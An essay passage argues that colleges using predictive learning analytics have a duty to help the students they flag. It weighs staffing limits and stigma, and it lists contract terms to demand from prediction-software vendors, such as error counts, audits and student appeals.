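Paul Prinsloo and Sharon Slade argue in *An elephant in the learning analytics room* (2017) that institutions have a moral and legal obligation to act on what they learn from student data. They say institutions must put enough resources into help that works, as well as protect privacy. They accept that limited funding and poor coordination between departments restrict what an institution can do.

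The case that colleges should act on their predictions seems strong. Colleges justify collecting the data by saying it helps students. Once a college has a list of students who will probably fail, it can no longer say it didn't know, and doing nothing becomes a choice. A college that can't act on its predictions should ask why it makes them.

The most obvious objection to a duty to help flagged students is limited staff. Suppose each of 150 flagged students needs three half-hour meetings. An adviser with 15 free hours a week would need 15 weeks, about a whole semester, to provide those 225 hours. A college can't have a duty to do the impossible, but it can raise the cut-off, offer group sessions, or hire an adviser instead of buying the software. A drawback of raising the cut-off is that the college still has the scores of the students it has decided not to call.

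Some students don't want to be singled out. In McConvey and colleagues' example, a successful student took being flagged as a sign that she didn't belong. This is a good reason to treat the obligation as a duty to offer help, which adult students can refuse, and to offer it to a whole class where possible. It is a weaker reason to do nothing, because a failing student may be just as embarrassed to ask for help.

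In several of the trials, phone calls and messages made little difference, so a college that does nothing more has not clearly met its obligation. If a model keeps predicting that a third of students will fail one course, changing the course may be more useful than contacting the students.

### What to ask a vendor

McConvey and colleagues write that public funding for Ontario's colleges fell from 54% to 32% over a decade, which helped push the colleges to buy prediction software. They write that students "live with errors they cannot see or contest". Schools have the most influence before signing a contract, especially if several buy together.

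| Ask for | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact outcome definition | It shows whether transfers and late graduates count as failures |
| A test on the school's own past students | Otherwise predictions made in eighth grade take at least four years to check |
| Yearly counts of correct flags, false alarms, missed students and correct non-flags, by group and by site | Counts also show how few students a rate is based on |
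| The cut-off, the scores and the right to move the cut-off | The school can match the list to its staff and to the use of the flag |
| Notice before the model changes, with the old and new lists | Staff can see who has lost a place |
| Permission to use an outside auditor and publish the results | A confidentiality clause could otherwise keep the errors secret |

The vendor can't produce the yearly counts alone. It needs the outcomes from the school, which should also record who got help.

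The contract should also let a student see the flag, the main data behind it, who can view it and when it expires. If an absence was recorded by mistake, the vendor should recalculate the score by a fixed deadline. If the data are right but the student disagrees with the flag, a staff member who knows the student should be able to remove it and record why.

Such an appeal only helps students who have been flagged, because a missed student gets no notice and has nothing to contest. Schools can deal with this by letting any student, parent or teacher ask for the same help without a flag. Staff could then count how many of these requests were for students the model had not flagged, which would give them an early sign of how many it misses.
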